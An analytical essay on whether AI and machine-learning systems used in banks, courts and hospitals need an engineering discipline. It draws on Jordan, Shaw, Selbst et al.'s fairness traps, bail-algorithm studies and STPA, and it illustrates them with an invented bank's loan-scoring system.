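# An engineering discipline for AI systems in social institutions: the abstractions it would need and how to test them

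## The call for a new engineering discipline

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a job or a benefit. A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions or decisions using a rule that its developers fitted to example data instead of writing by hand. In supervised learning, each example comes with a known answer, such as whether a borrower repaid, and the fitted rule then supplies answers for new cases. Several authors hold that people build and install such systems without an engineering discipline, meaning a shared body of knowledge from which a designer could work out beforehand how a system will behave once people depend on it. These and other authors propose core concepts for the discipline, including system safety, reliability, robustness, feedback, incentive alignment and accountability.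 Whether principles built on these concepts would hold across lending, medicine and policing is an open question.

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a well-known case for a new engineering discipline in *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2019). He describes an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy, when a geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus and said they were markers for Down syndrome, with a risk of 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, which draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would settle the matter, but it carried a risk of roughly 1 in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the 1 in 20 figure to a British study from about a decade earlier, in which the spots did predict Down syndrome. But his wife's scan was done on a newer machine with a few hundred more pixels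 per square inch than the one in the study, and Jordan concluded that the spots were probably noise that the older machine would not have shown. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained a rise in Down syndrome diagnoses that had begun when the new machine arrived. The couple declined amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter.

This is thin evidence, since it is one family's story and the only sign that false diagnoses had gone up is a geneticist's remark, but it describes a kind of failure exactly. The British researchers had established a real relationship, the manufacturer had improved the scanner, and the geneticist had applied published knowledge, yet the combination led to a mistake. Jordan treats it as a problem of provenance, a term from database research that covers where data arose, what people inferred from them, and whether those inferences still apply to the case at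 hand.

Jordan concludes that an engineering discipline with "principles of analysis and design" is missing. People put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and some of them fell down. Civil engineers later built on physics, and chemical engineers on chemistry. Jordan proposes that the new discipline would build on ideas such as information, uncertainty, inference and optimisation. It would also need the social sciences, because so much of its material is data about people. He took the theme further in 2025 with an argument about modular design. The Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) endorsed the call in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*. She singled out the demand that systems "should be built to work as claimed", but thought Jordan had passed over a lesson from history and an important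 dimension of the engineering problem.

Six years after Jordan's essay, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine made a similar call from the perspective of safety engineering. Its report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), finds that putting machine-learning components safely into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline that draws from ML and systems engineering" (Finding S-4). Systems engineering deals with making many parts work together as a whole. The committee traces the need to a difference in working habits. Safety engineers model the system, write a functional specification for each component, and work out how each part can fail and what would follow. Machine-learning researchers have mostly measured components in isolation, and their accuracy figures fall far short of what safety engineers require of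 a critical system. The training examples for a learned component also take the place of a written specification, so engineers have no such document to check the component against.

The committee's scope is much narrower than Jordan's. The National Academies define safety as protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm, and the committee's cases are automated vehicles, robots in health care and the power grid. The committee excludes fairness, privacy and economic inequality, though it grants that they deserve urgent attention, and it did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots. A bank wrongly refusing a family a mortgage would therefore fall outside its scope. The finding supports a fairly strong part of Jordan's case, that the knowledge needed to join the two fields is missing even where engineers have decades of practice and everyone can recognise the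 harm. It gives much less support to the idea that one discipline could also serve courts, banks and welfare offices, where people disagree about what counts as a harm.

### From craft to engineering

Both calls assume that engineering is more than skilled building. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on that difference for decades. Her lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, describe how a field moves from craft through commercial practice to professional engineering, using bridges as the model.

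Roman builders improved their bridges through failure and repair, without using mathematics to settle size or shape. Their construction methods lasted into the nineteenth century. In the commercial stage, which Shaw places in the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, builders made longer and lighter spans, used rules of thumb about proportions, and adopted new materials such as cast iron. They could build well beyond what they understood, which Shaw illustrates with the Dee Bridge disaster of 1847, when a cast-iron railway bridge collapsed. The engineering stage required theories of how forces combine (statics) and how beams bend (the strength of materials). Tables of the properties of materials date from about 1750, the formal analysis of a whole bridge from about 1850, and a systematic theory from about 1950. By the time of the lecture, Pennsylvania's transport department required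 engineers to design simple bridges with its own software.

According to Shaw, the hardest problem in this history was identifying the proper basic concepts, such as force. Roman builders knew a great deal about stone, mortar and rivers, but they had no concept they could use in calculations for arches, beams and domes alike. Reliability, robustness, incentive alignment and the other proposed abstractions are candidates for the same role in AI systems. An abstraction here is a description that keeps only the few properties a designer needs.

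Shaw also gives four marks of engineering. Engineers make trade-offs because their time, knowledge and resources are limited. They base their decisions on the best codified knowledge, which is science where there is any. They use reference works to draw on the experience of others. And they analyse a design to predict the properties of the thing they build. As a result, Shaw writes, engineering "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". By this standard the ultrasound service was a craft, because finding its fault took a virtuoso, in this case a professor of statistics who happened to be married to the patient.

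The history of software suggests that an engineering discipline can take decades to form. The organisers of a 1968 NATO conference chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke attention to projects that ran late, cost too much and failed to meet their specifications. Shaw (1990), in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, judged that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. Gibbs (1994), in *Software's Chronic Crisis*, still called it "a term of aspiration", and reported that about three quarters of the 261 organisations graded on a five-level scale of good practice were at the lowest level. InfoQ's *Software – Is it "Engineering" Yet?* (2015) summarises a 2015 talk in which Shaw's answer was again "not yet". Companies had by then learned a lot about running projects, from estimating schedules to releasing software in small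 steps. In Shaw's account, these methods supported commercial practice but did not supply the codified technical knowledge that engineering requires. The same may prove true of many practices that organisations now adopt for AI, such as review boards, documentation templates and sign-off procedures. They can bring order to the work and still leave a designer unable to predict what the finished system will do.

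Software architecture, the study of how a program's large parts fit together, did follow Shaw's path. Programmers had long used informal names for common arrangements. In the 1990s researchers catalogued these arrangements and described the kind of reasoning each one permits. For example, a designer can use control theory to reason about an arrangement that keeps adjusting itself towards a target. Even so, Shaw estimates that a software idea usually takes 15 to 20 years to go from basic research to wide use. If the same pace applied to the discipline Jordan called for in 2019, it would still be young in the 2030s.

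### Normal and radical design

Shaw's stages describe a whole field. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical research engineer who became a historian of technology, drew a related distinction between normal and radical design for individual design tasks. In normal design, as Vincenti wrote in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer "knows at the outset how the device in question works", knows its customary features, and has good reason to expect that a device built along those lines will do its job. Before the jet age, a designer of aircraft engines took for granted a petrol-fuelled, four-stroke piston engine, and even the arrangement of its cylinders, and tried to make it lighter, more fuel-efficient or more powerful. In radical design, the engineer does not know how to arrange the device, or perhaps even how it works, and cannot presume it will succeed. The inventors of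 the turbojet, for example, aimed only for an engine good enough to deserve further development. Vincenti adds that some cases fall in between, and that normal design, which accounts for most engineering, also requires invention.

Michael Jackson, a software researcher at the Open University, uses the distinction to explain why some fields learn so little from their failures. Between 1985 and 1987, software defects in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Jackson points out in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that the investigators had standard names for the physical parts (the turntable, the flattener, the mirror) but not for the software parts, because no normal design for such software existed. Their recommendations therefore concerned general matters such as documentation, testing and audit trails, and software defects of the same kind contributed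 to further radiation accidents some twenty-five years later. By contrast, when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shook itself apart in a moderate wind in 1940, bridge designers could draw a specific lesson about an established kind of structure.

Normal design also takes time to form. Karl Benz gave his first car a single front wheel, probably because he could not work out how to steer two. A carriage builder had patented the solution about seventy years earlier, but Benz did not know of it. His invention had produced an international industry by about 1905, but Jackson dates the car's normal design only to the 1920s. By that standard, commercial success and wide use are weak evidence that a field has become an engineering discipline.

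Jackson argues that the established branches of engineering succeed above all because they specialise, which is awkward for Jordan's call for a new discipline for AI. Civil engineers do not design cars, and nobody practises a general "tangible engineering" that covers bridges, engines and chemical plants. By the same reasoning, AI would need separate disciplines for separate domains, meaning fields of use with their own institutions, such as lending, medicine or policing. A defender of Jordan could reply that Jackson's own catalogue includes specialisations by theory as well as by product. Control engineering is a specialisation by theory, and its methods are used for both aircraft and chemical plants. The disagreement then depends on whether a notion such as robustness applies across domains, as control theory does, or is specific to one kind of product, like the steering geometry of a car.

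Jackson retells a case from Vincenti that shows how hard it is to guess which measurable properties will satisfy a vague demand. By about 1918 pilots were asking for aircraft that were stable, responsive and unsurprising to fly. Designers, pilots and instrument engineers took until about 1940 to find the main properties that would give pilots what they wanted, and their answers applied to the standard aircraft of the day, with one straight wing and a tail at the rear. A demand that a loan-scoring system be "fair" or "trustworthy" is at roughly the same stage as the pilots' demand in 1918, before engineers knew which measurable properties would meet it.

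### A bank's loan-scoring system

The proposed notions are easier to compare when applied to the same case. This report uses an invented bank with invented figures.

The bank makes personal loans. Applicants report their income, employment and debts. The bank's analysts fitted a model to records of past loans, and it gives each application a score, the estimated probability that the applicant will default. The bank automatically approves applications that score below 5 percent and refuses those that score above 20 percent. Loan officers decide the cases in between, and may ask for documents. Managers choose the two cut-offs, set the officers' targets and decide when to replace the model. A regulator inspects the bank's records, receives complaints and can impose penalties.

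The model, the database and each human reviewer are components, or parts, of a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations, rules and machines together produce an outcome. Here the outcome is who gets credit and on what terms. Jackson makes a similar point about radiotherapy. A radiotherapy system succeeds if patients receive the prescribed dose in the prescribed place, so its developers need to consider the staff's procedures and the patients' behaviour as well. Like courts, markets and hospitals, the bank is also an institution, a lasting set of rules and roles that governs how people deal with one another. These rules and roles matter to the designer because they existed before the model and will shape what people do with its scores.

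The ultrasound failure could easily happen at this bank too. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score depends on one marker, whether the applicant has three or more open debts, and that clerks enter the number from documents. Of every 1,000 applicants, 50 would default. Of those 50, 40 have the marker, as do 95 of the 950 who would repay. So 40 of the 135 applicants with the marker would default, or about 30 percent, and the model returns that score. The bank then replaces the clerks with a more thorough automatic data feed that also counts dormant store cards. As a result, another 95 applicants who would repay now have the marker. The same 40 defaulters are now among 230 applicants with the marker, so the default rate for this group is about 17 percent, but the model still returns 30 percent.

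At 17 percent, these applicants should go to a loan officer. Instead, the bank automatically refuses them all, including 95 more good customers in every thousand than before. Because it never lends to those customers, it never learns that they would have repaid. The analysts fitted the model correctly, and the data feed captures more than the clerks did. But in the bank as described, nobody is responsible for checking whether the old relationship still holds with the new feed.

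### What has changed since 2019

Jordan's judgments about AI itself are now dated. He thought researchers were very far from human-like intelligence in machines, and he counted reasoning in language and pursuing long-term goals among the major open problems. Models now reason through difficult problems in words and carry out long tasks on their own. The National Academies committee described its work as a snapshot of knowledge at the end of 2024, so its view that large general-purpose models fall short of safety standards also needs checking against newer systems.

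The argument for a discipline rests on Jordan's claim that success in imitating human intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for building good systems of inference and decision. His own example supports this, since an improvement to a scanner introduced the error and no AI was involved. In the bank, a far more powerful model fitted to the clerks' records would return the same 30 percent, because that is the correct answer for those records.

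More capable AI weakens the part of the case that rests on virtuosos being scarce. An AI system could now do much of what Jordan did at the clinic: find the original study, compare the two scanners and point out the mismatch. But somebody would still have to assign the check, give the system access to both sets of records, and have the authority to stop the refusals while the bank looks into them. Those are choices about how to organise the bank, and the bank has to make them however good the model is. According to InfoQ's report of her 2015 talk, Shaw observed that more automation leaves less opportunity for human oversight and so increases the need for engineering. If the bank lets a stronger model decide the middle cases too, it loses the loan officers, who are most likely to notice that an applicant's papers no longer match the data feed.

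## What an abstraction must do, and the case against it

A basic concept such as force has four properties that make it useful to a bridge designer, and a candidate like robustness or accountability would need the same properties to be useful for AI systems. It is general, meaning people can define it without reference to any one product. It is measurable. It gives guidance, so a designer who finds a bad value knows what to change. It is separable, meaning a designer can reason about one part at a time and still reach correct conclusions about the whole.

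Load and stress do all four jobs in a bridge. The load on a part is the force it has to carry, and the stress is that force divided by the area of material carrying it. Engineers use the same definition for crane hooks and aircraft wings. They can calculate stress from a drawing or from how far the metal stretches. A steel plate that carries one million newtons across 10,000 square millimetres is under a stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre. Halving the plate's thickness would double the stress. If the stress is too high, a designer can thicken the plate, choose a stronger steel or reduce the load.

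The parts of a separable design can affect each other a great deal, as long as a few known quantities capture the effects. A blog post, *a basic design error in software* (2013), imagines novices who split a bridge into pilings, cabling, superstructure and roadway, and give each to a different team. They soon find that the weight of the roadway changes what the other teams have to build. Real engineers still divide the work, because load describes how one part affects the next. The piling team needs to know the force from above and very little else about the road.

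In 2007 the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed into the river. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to a design error in the gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that hold a truss together at its joints. The plates at 8 of the 112 main joints were about half as thick as they should have been, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Steel Plates in Collapsed Bridge Inadequate from Design Error, NTSB Says* (2008). Engineers reconstructed the original calculations in a *Design Adequacy Report* and compared the demand on the joints with their capacity. This allowed them to identify the faulty parts, and the agency to recommend specific calculations for similar bridges. Yet the error had gone unnoticed for 40 years, through several design reviews, two load ratings and frequent inspections, as Engineers Ireland's *The I-35W highway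 bridge collapse* recounts. Even a good abstraction helps only if someone applies it to the part that matters. But the plates were too thin regardless of what the reviewers did, so an engineer can describe the fault in the steel without describing the institution that missed it.

### Jordan's argument from modular design

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) treats separability, which he calls modularity, as central to the history of engineering. His premise is that chemical and electrical engineers brought very complex phenomena under control by developing modular, transparent design concepts. These concepts let them design large systems piece by piece and find and repair failures, and they let several parties help develop and regulate the systems.

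Jordan adds that both fields could build on basic laws, Schrödinger's equation for matter at the atomic scale and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Engineers can use such laws to work out which simplifications are safe. For example, Maxwell's equations imply that an electrical engineer can treat a circuit as separate resistors and capacitors joined by perfect wires if the circuit is, roughly, much smaller than the wavelength of its signals. Jordan's last premise is that AI involves cognitive, social, commercial and scientific phenomena that are also exceedingly complex, but that "we are winging it," with no equivalent of Maxwell's equations for them.

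The claim about modularity is only partly right. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) points out that designers of computer chips can choose their modules freely, while designers of jet engines cannot, or prefer not to divide the engine so finely. He attributes the difference mainly to how much power a system needs to operate. Yet jet engines come from a mature discipline. A defender of Jordan could answer that Jordan meant modular concepts, not modular products, and that engine designers do reason with separable quantities such as stress and temperature. That answer seems fair, but it makes the premise weaker than it first sounds.

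The history of chemical engineering weakens the premise about basic laws. When Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, chemical engineers were already analysing plants as sequences of "unit operations", such as distillation and filtration, a term that dates from 1915. They could rely on the conservation of mass and energy, but they worked out their modules largely from practice and measurement, long before anyone could derive them from atomic physics. The lack of an equivalent of Maxwell's equations for society is therefore less discouraging than Jordan suggests. A designer of loan-scoring systems might make considerable progress with abstractions as modest as unit operations.

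Jordan wants to blend three styles of thinking. Computational thinking uses ideas from computer science, such as modularity, abstraction and scaling. Inferential thinking is reasoning from the cases in a data set to cases outside it, with a measure of the uncertainty. A bank needs only computation to look up its clients' average balance, but it needs inference to score a new applicant from old loan records. Economic thinking deals with people who have their own goals and know things the designer does not, such as an applicant who expects to lose her job. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove this uncertainty. Jordan says that academic disciplines have already formed around each pair of styles, but that each makes only limited use of the third.

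This conclusion does not follow from the premises about modularity and basic laws. Jordan takes the lack of basic laws as a reason to rely on general principles such as experimentation, openness and humility. A separate argument for the blend is that computer scientists developed their habits for systems with limited, carefully designed contact with the outside world, while systems used in society have to cope with uncertainty and strategic people.

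This separate argument is a good one, and Jordan gives an example similar to the bank. A platform gives people access to credit for a fee, learns from their data, and sells the data to other companies. Customers who dislike the loss of privacy may leave. The platform can promise to add random noise to the data before selling it, which attracts customers, but buyers then pay less. Choosing the amount of noise requires knowing how to add it (computation), how much less accurate it makes buyers' estimates (inference), and how customers and buyers will respond (economics).

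The example shows that a designer may need all three styles, but not that three are enough. To predict what the parties will do, the designer has to give each one a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much that party values it. Jordan expects the blend of styles to turn fairness and privacy into trade-offs of this kind. Many lawyers and sociologists would deny that a designer may put fairness on such a scale. A style of thinking also does not do all four jobs required of an abstraction. The bank can use it to decide what kind of expert to hire, but the expert still needs a quantity to measure.

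### Fairness and the abstraction error

The most serious objection to the search for abstractions comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They criticize research on making machine-learning models fair, a field they have worked in. Researchers there usually define fairness as a mathematical property of a model's inputs and outputs, then adjust the model until it has that property. Selbst and colleagues reply that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a model is only one part of such a system. They call it an "abstraction error" to describe a model as fair apart from its setting. If they are right, fairness differs from stress in an important way, because an engineer can find a weak plate by examining the plate, whereas nobody can find unfairness by examining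 only the model.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames, or places to draw the boundary of the system. The algorithmic frame contains the recorded features of each case and the known answers, and a designer working in it asks only how well the model captures the relation between them. Fairness cannot be defined within this frame. In the data frame, the designer also questions the features and answers themselves, for example by asking whether old loan records reflect prejudice, and checks whether the model refuses one group more often. The sociotechnical frame includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output.

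The choice of frame affects what an analyst would notice at the bank whose new data feed counted dormant store cards as debts. In the algorithmic frame, she would find nothing wrong, because the model fits the clerks' records. In the data frame, she could notice that the new feed counts debts differently. She would see only in the sociotechnical frame that the bank refuses the affected applicants automatically and so never finds out who would have repaid.

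### The judge who follows the score some of the time

Selbst and colleagues' main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A risk-assessment tool estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime, and a vendor may guarantee that the tool's thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit. But the judge makes the decision, so the guarantee depends on her following the tool.

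Suppose the tool scores 1,000 defendants in each of two groups from 1 to 10 and recommends detention at 8 or above. In each group, 200 people score that high, so the recommendations show no disparity. One judge is stricter than the tool and detains everyone who scores 7 or above. If 50 people in the first group and 150 in the second score exactly 7, she detains 250 people in the first and 350 in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points, even though she treats people with equal scores alike. Another judge follows every recommendation to detain, but also detains 10 percent of the people recommended for release in the first group and 20 percent in the second. He detains 280 and 360, a gap of 8 points, so the vendor's guarantee fails in both courtrooms even though the tool is the same.

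Judges often depart from such tools' recommendations. In 2011 Kentucky made a risk assessment mandatory and set release without money bail as the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years had fallen below its old level. The median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of these defendants, and others to almost none. The economist Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky, found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, much like the second judge in the example.

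*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of them. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases where the judge did not see it and 75.5 percent where the judge did, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions. The tool's accuracy is not a measure of the court's accuracy, because judges who saw the recommendation still decided differently in about a quarter of cases.

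### The five traps

Leaving the judge out of the analysis is what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap. They describe four others.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a solution from one social setting to another where its assumptions don't hold. Selbst and colleagues cite light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there partly because the engineers had not considered how villages share a generator or pay for electricity. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) note that researchers on fair machine learning may treat loan decisions and pretrial detention as the same problem, even though a detained defendant cannot try another court the way a rejected loan applicant can try another bank.

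The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole of a disputed concept. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica called it unfair because its error rates differed between racial groups, and its makers called it fair because its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both findings can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of future reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 40 percent, and 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10 percent. The court cannot determine by mathematics which figure it should equalise. Selbst and colleagues add that the law often cares about how someone reached a decision. An employer who fires a worker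 because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same.

The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports an example from Albright's research, again in Kentucky. Judges there were already receiving risk ratings when the legislature added the recommendation of release without money bail. Lenient decisions then rose by 50 percent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, although the scoring method had not changed. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, since some of the blame for a bad outcome would now fall on the legislature.

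The last trap is the solutionism trap, in which designers never consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. A textbook chapter, *Science and Technology Studies*, mentions Dutch welfare law, which allows exceptions to the standard criteria when someone's personal circumstances are compelling. Nobody can list all such circumstances in advance, so a model may be the wrong tool.

Separability is hard to achieve for fairness even when no human intervenes between the parts. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mainly uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of the good outcome. In symbols, |*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*), where *p* is a person's chance of that outcome and *D* measures how much persons *u* and *v* differ for that purpose.

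They then consider two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, who compete for a single space on a web page. Suppose *u* and *v* are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5. The household advertiser bids for *u* with probability 0.8 and for *v* with 0.2, because *u* is more likely to buy, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. Each advertiser is fair for its own purpose, but *u* sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and *v* with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento prove that failures of this kind can arise under any rule for choosing between the bids.

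They also propose a fix, in which the platform first picks one advertiser at random, without looking at the person, and then lets only that advertiser decide. If the platform picks with a fair coin, *u* and *v* each see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. So a designer can sometimes make fairness separable, at least under a fixed definition, by choosing how the parts combine. The platform can make that choice, but a court that buys a risk score has far less control over how its judges will combine the score with everything else they know.

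### Where to draw the boundary

One reply to the objection is to accept it and widen the boundary of the abstraction. Selbst and colleagues recommend this themselves, but they concede that including every person and thing that touches the tool would eliminate the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one technical and one social element, such as a score and the officials who use it.

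Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) go further in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*. They describe society as a system of agents, the "precepts" that drive them (needs, beliefs about causes, goals), and the things they produce, including machine-learning systems. They want developers to work with the people affected by a problem to identify its causes, using diagrams and models that show feedback and delays. This could well reveal something the bank's analysts had missed. But Martin and colleagues call the task daunting and acknowledge that precepts are mostly invisible and extremely difficult to measure. A designer who includes them gains a fuller picture but largely gives up the second job of an abstraction. Andrus and colleagues' position is more workable. They say that technical work will always need a boundary, so researchers should learn to choose one deliberately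 and explain the choice to the people it affects.

Another reply is to abstract the design process and leave the solution to each setting. Selbst and colleagues propose going through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build anything. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) takes a similar approach. It treats fairness as something to manage and trace across people and software, and uses known root causes of unfairness as prompts for finding hazards, or conditions that could lead to harm.

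Such a procedure is general, and an inspector can check whether the bank followed it. It may even be part of fairness where the law gives people a right to a proper procedure. It is weaker as guidance, because a designer can answer every question conscientiously and still not know who will get a loan. The review *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) raises the related worry that building fairness into the development process makes auditing possible but can separate the idea of fairness from the conditions in which people use the technology.

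A wider boundary also makes measurement harder. A bank that wants to count its loan officers' mistakes can see which borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Courts have it too, since nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment avoids part of the problem.

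Suppose the bank shows the score to its officers for a random half of the middle cases, with 1,000 applications in each half. Officers approve 700 people in each half. With the score, 640 of them repay and 60 default; without it, 620 repay and 80 default. The bank does not know how many people in each thousand would have repaid if approved, but random assignment makes that number, *N*, about the same in both halves. The officers therefore wrongly refuse *N* − 640 good customers with the score and *N* − 620 without it. *N* cancels when the bank compares the two, so the score prevents 20 wrong refusals and 20 bad loans per thousand applications. The bank still does not know how many mistakes its officers make in total. The method also assumes that seeing the score affects repayment only through the officer's decision, so an officer who told applicants their scores might bias the result.

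This is a lot of work to learn one difference about one arrangement. According to Selbst and colleagues, courts have used risk assessments for more than a century, yet *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the Dane County trial, describes that trial as apparently the first real-world randomised test of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why narrower evidence cannot replace such a test. How well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with its advice are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Their review finds that the tools have predictive power but have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

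A model that builds in the habits of one court is also harder to reuse in another. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky, where voters elect judges, with New Jersey, where the governor appoints them. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a broad bail reform that included risk assessment. The two states' reforms differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot prove that appointing judges made the difference, but it suggests that a figure for how judges respond in one state is a poor guide to how they respond in another.

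Even so, the objection of Selbst and colleagues is stronger against some kinds of reuse than others. Engineers use the same definition of stress for every bridge but calculate its value for each one. The override rate, meaning the share of cases in which officials depart from a recommendation, is general in the same way. A bank and a court can both use the measure, but each has to calculate its own rate, and a principle based on it would need a separate test of whether it holds in both places. The rate gives too little guidance, because a high rate can reflect prejudice or good judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor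 predictor of how a defendant will behave.

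## Safety as a property of the whole system

Selbst and colleagues argue that nobody can find unfairness by examining only the model. Safety engineers had already reached a similar conclusion from accidents in which every part did its job. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software kept the thrust reversers locked until sensors showed that the plane was on the ground, because reversers slow a plane after landing but are dangerous in flight. Thomas (2018), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists the conditions, which included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the water instead of spinning. The software worked as its designers intended, so the reversers did not open for nine seconds,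 and by then the plane was more than halfway down the runway. It ran off the end, and two people died.

The software had a bad specification, but testers who checked the software against that specification would have found nothing wrong. To choose a better threshold, an engineer has to think about weather, runways, how pilots land in a crosswind, and what happens if the reversers open in the air. Airbus later lowered the threshold from 6.3 tons to 2, which gave up a little protection against one kind of accident to gain protection against another.

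Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, trace this idea to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that failure can be a "normal" behaviour of a complex system, meaning one that its structure allows even when every part works as expected. Nancy Leveson built an engineering method on a related idea. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts interact. An aircraft's weight, by contrast, is just the sum of the weights of its parts.

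According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers can study parts separately and combine the results if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as together, and have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on one another. Engineers must also be able to examine the interactions two at a time. The bank fails the feedback condition because its decisions determine which borrowers it can learn from.

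Perrow and Leveson disagree about the remedy. Extra controls add complexity, which in Perrow's view can add risk. Leveson and Thomas's own book gives an example. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off on arrival, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Kroll and colleagues report Leveson's answer that engineers should derive each control from an explicit model of the whole system, and should prefer a redesign that eliminates the danger.

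### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and Thomas's method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on an accident model called STAMP, in which safety is a problem of control. In this model, people, software and organisations have to keep the system within certain limits, and accidents happen when they do not. The method has four steps, which the bank's new data feed can illustrate. The feed counts dormant store cards as debts, which leads the bank to refuse 95 more good customers in every thousand applicants.

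The analyst first lists the losses, which can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. This is broader than the National Academies' definition of harm, so it can include wrongful refusal, where the bank denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. The list should also include the bank's losses from unpaid loans, because otherwise a bank that approved everybody would count as the safest.

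The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A hazard should be something the designers can control. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the bank cannot control whether an applicant would repay, but it can control whether it rates people as much riskier than they are, so that error is the hazard. The analyst restates the hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the bank must not rate a group of applicants as much riskier than it is. A second constraint is that if the bank does make this error, it must detect it and stop refusing people because of it.

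In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller takes control actions and receives feedback. It also has a process model, a picture of what it controls that may be wrong. At the bank, the regulator controls the managers, who can suspend automatic refusals, and the managers control the scoring software and the loan officers. The analysts and managers receive repayment records, but the diagram has no feedback from refused applicants.

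The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds. The table shows how these apply to two of the bank's control actions.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Software refuses an application automatically | Managers suspend automatic refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The software does not refuse someone who is very likely to default, so the bank makes a bad loan | Managers let refusals continue after the data feed changes |
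| Taking the action | The software refuses a reliable applicant who has several unused store cards | Managers suspend refusals when the scores are sound, and overloaded loan officers make hasty decisions |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software refuses an application before corrected documents arrive | Managers act three months after the change |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Not applicable, because a refusal has no duration | Managers resume refusals before anyone has rechecked the model |

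If the bank receives 2,000 applications a month, the delay in the third row would cause 570 good customers to lose their loans in three months. Leveson and Thomas say the four kinds are provably complete, which means only that any unsafe use of a listed action falls under one of them. An analyst can still leave an action out of the diagram or overlook the circumstances that make it unsafe.

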